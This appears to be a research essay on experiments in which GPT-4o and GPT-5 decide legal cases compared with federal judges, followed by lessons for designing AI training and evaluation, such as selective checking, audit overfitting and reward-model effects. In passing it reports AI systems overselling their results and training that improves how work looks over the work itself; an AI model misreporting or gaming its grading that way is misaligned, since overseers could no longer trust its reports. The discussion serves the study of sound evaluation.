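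Two experiments show how language models decide a case when simply asked to. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier study. The materials varied in whether precedent favoured upholding the conviction and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs when precedent favoured doing so, and about 22 percentage points less often when it did not. Sympathy made no significant difference. It did affect the judges' decisions, on which precedent had no detectable effect.

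GPT-4o was more likely than not to uphold the conviction even when precedent was against it, so it did not follow precedent mechanically. It was also poor at predicting how real judges would vote. In every version of the case, it predicted that 17 or 18 out of 25 judges would uphold the conviction.

A later model, GPT-5, followed the law more strictly. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) used a car accident case in which judges had to decide which state's law applied. One state capped damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, and the other had no cap. GPT-5 reached the legally expected answer in all 200 runs, compared with 52 per cent of 61 federal judges. Because the 200 runs came from one model, they show how consistent it was, not how 200 independent judges would decide.

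The judges seem to have disliked the cap. They applied it in 31 per cent of cases, although the law called for it in 46 per cent. An AI judge trained on their rulings would agree with them more often if it ignored the law and never applied the cap (69 per cent of cases) than if it always followed the law (52 per cent).

Whether the judges were wrong is disputed. Posner and Saran note that one of the legal tests in the experiment left room for discretion, and that many legal scholars think judges should sometimes depart from the rules to do justice. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises a similar problem for language models, since past decisions may allow several answers to a new case and the best one may not be the closest fit. Precedents also change. Models tested for *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) had trouble recognising which Supreme Court decisions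 had been overruled, particularly when the language was old. Scoring models on their agreement with old rulings would not correct this weakness and could reward it.

Neither of Posner and Saran's experiments tests career concerns, because they did not vary who would see a ruling or what depended on it. GPT-5's results show that a model can follow precedent consistently without the prospect of promotion, but not that it would identify a precedent that was wrong.

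### Which lessons carry over

Selective checking distorts training even if the AI system has no reputation. Suppose graders check half of the answers that surprise them and a tenth of those they expected, and deduct a point for each error they find. An error then loses 0.5 points on average in a surprising answer and 0.1 in an expected one, so training will discourage errors less in expected answers. Checking answers at random removes the difference. If that is impractical, the graders can deduct 2 points for an error in a surprising answer and 10 for one in an expected answer, so that the average deduction is 1 point for both. Levy's evaluator could not make this adjustment, because Bayes' rule determines a judge's reputation.

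The case for keeping some measures out of training is also strong, and Kutasov and colleagues provide direct evidence for it. But a separate audit can become less reliable if the developer uses it to choose between models. Suppose 20 candidates are equally good and chance errors in their audit scores have a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest score will on average be almost 1.9 points too high, even if nobody trained on the audit. A developer who uses one audit to select a model therefore needs another to evaluate it.

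The advice to score results ahead of appearance has more mixed support. Prat's case for letting evaluators see outcomes but not decisions depends on evaluators inferring ability, which a reward model doesn't do. A simpler reason to score results is that training on how good the work looks can improve its appearance without improving the work. But results are hard to score on the tasks where Redwood Research's author saw the most overselling, and Zhu and Kang's experiments show how much harm wrong reference answers can do. Developers also shouldn't ignore reasoning altogether, because in Kutasov and colleagues' experiment, examples that explained why an action was right worked far better than examples that only showed the action.

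The predictions about when people agree with others and when they contradict them apply least well to AI systems. They depend on whether a person knows her own ability and on how an evaluator interprets each choice. A language model may estimate its own ability poorly, and a fixed reward model scores agreement the same way however common it becomes. A developer who wants to predict how training will change an assistant would learn more by measuring how the reward model scores different answers, including the few that score highest, than by reasoning as if the assistant wanted to make a certain impression.
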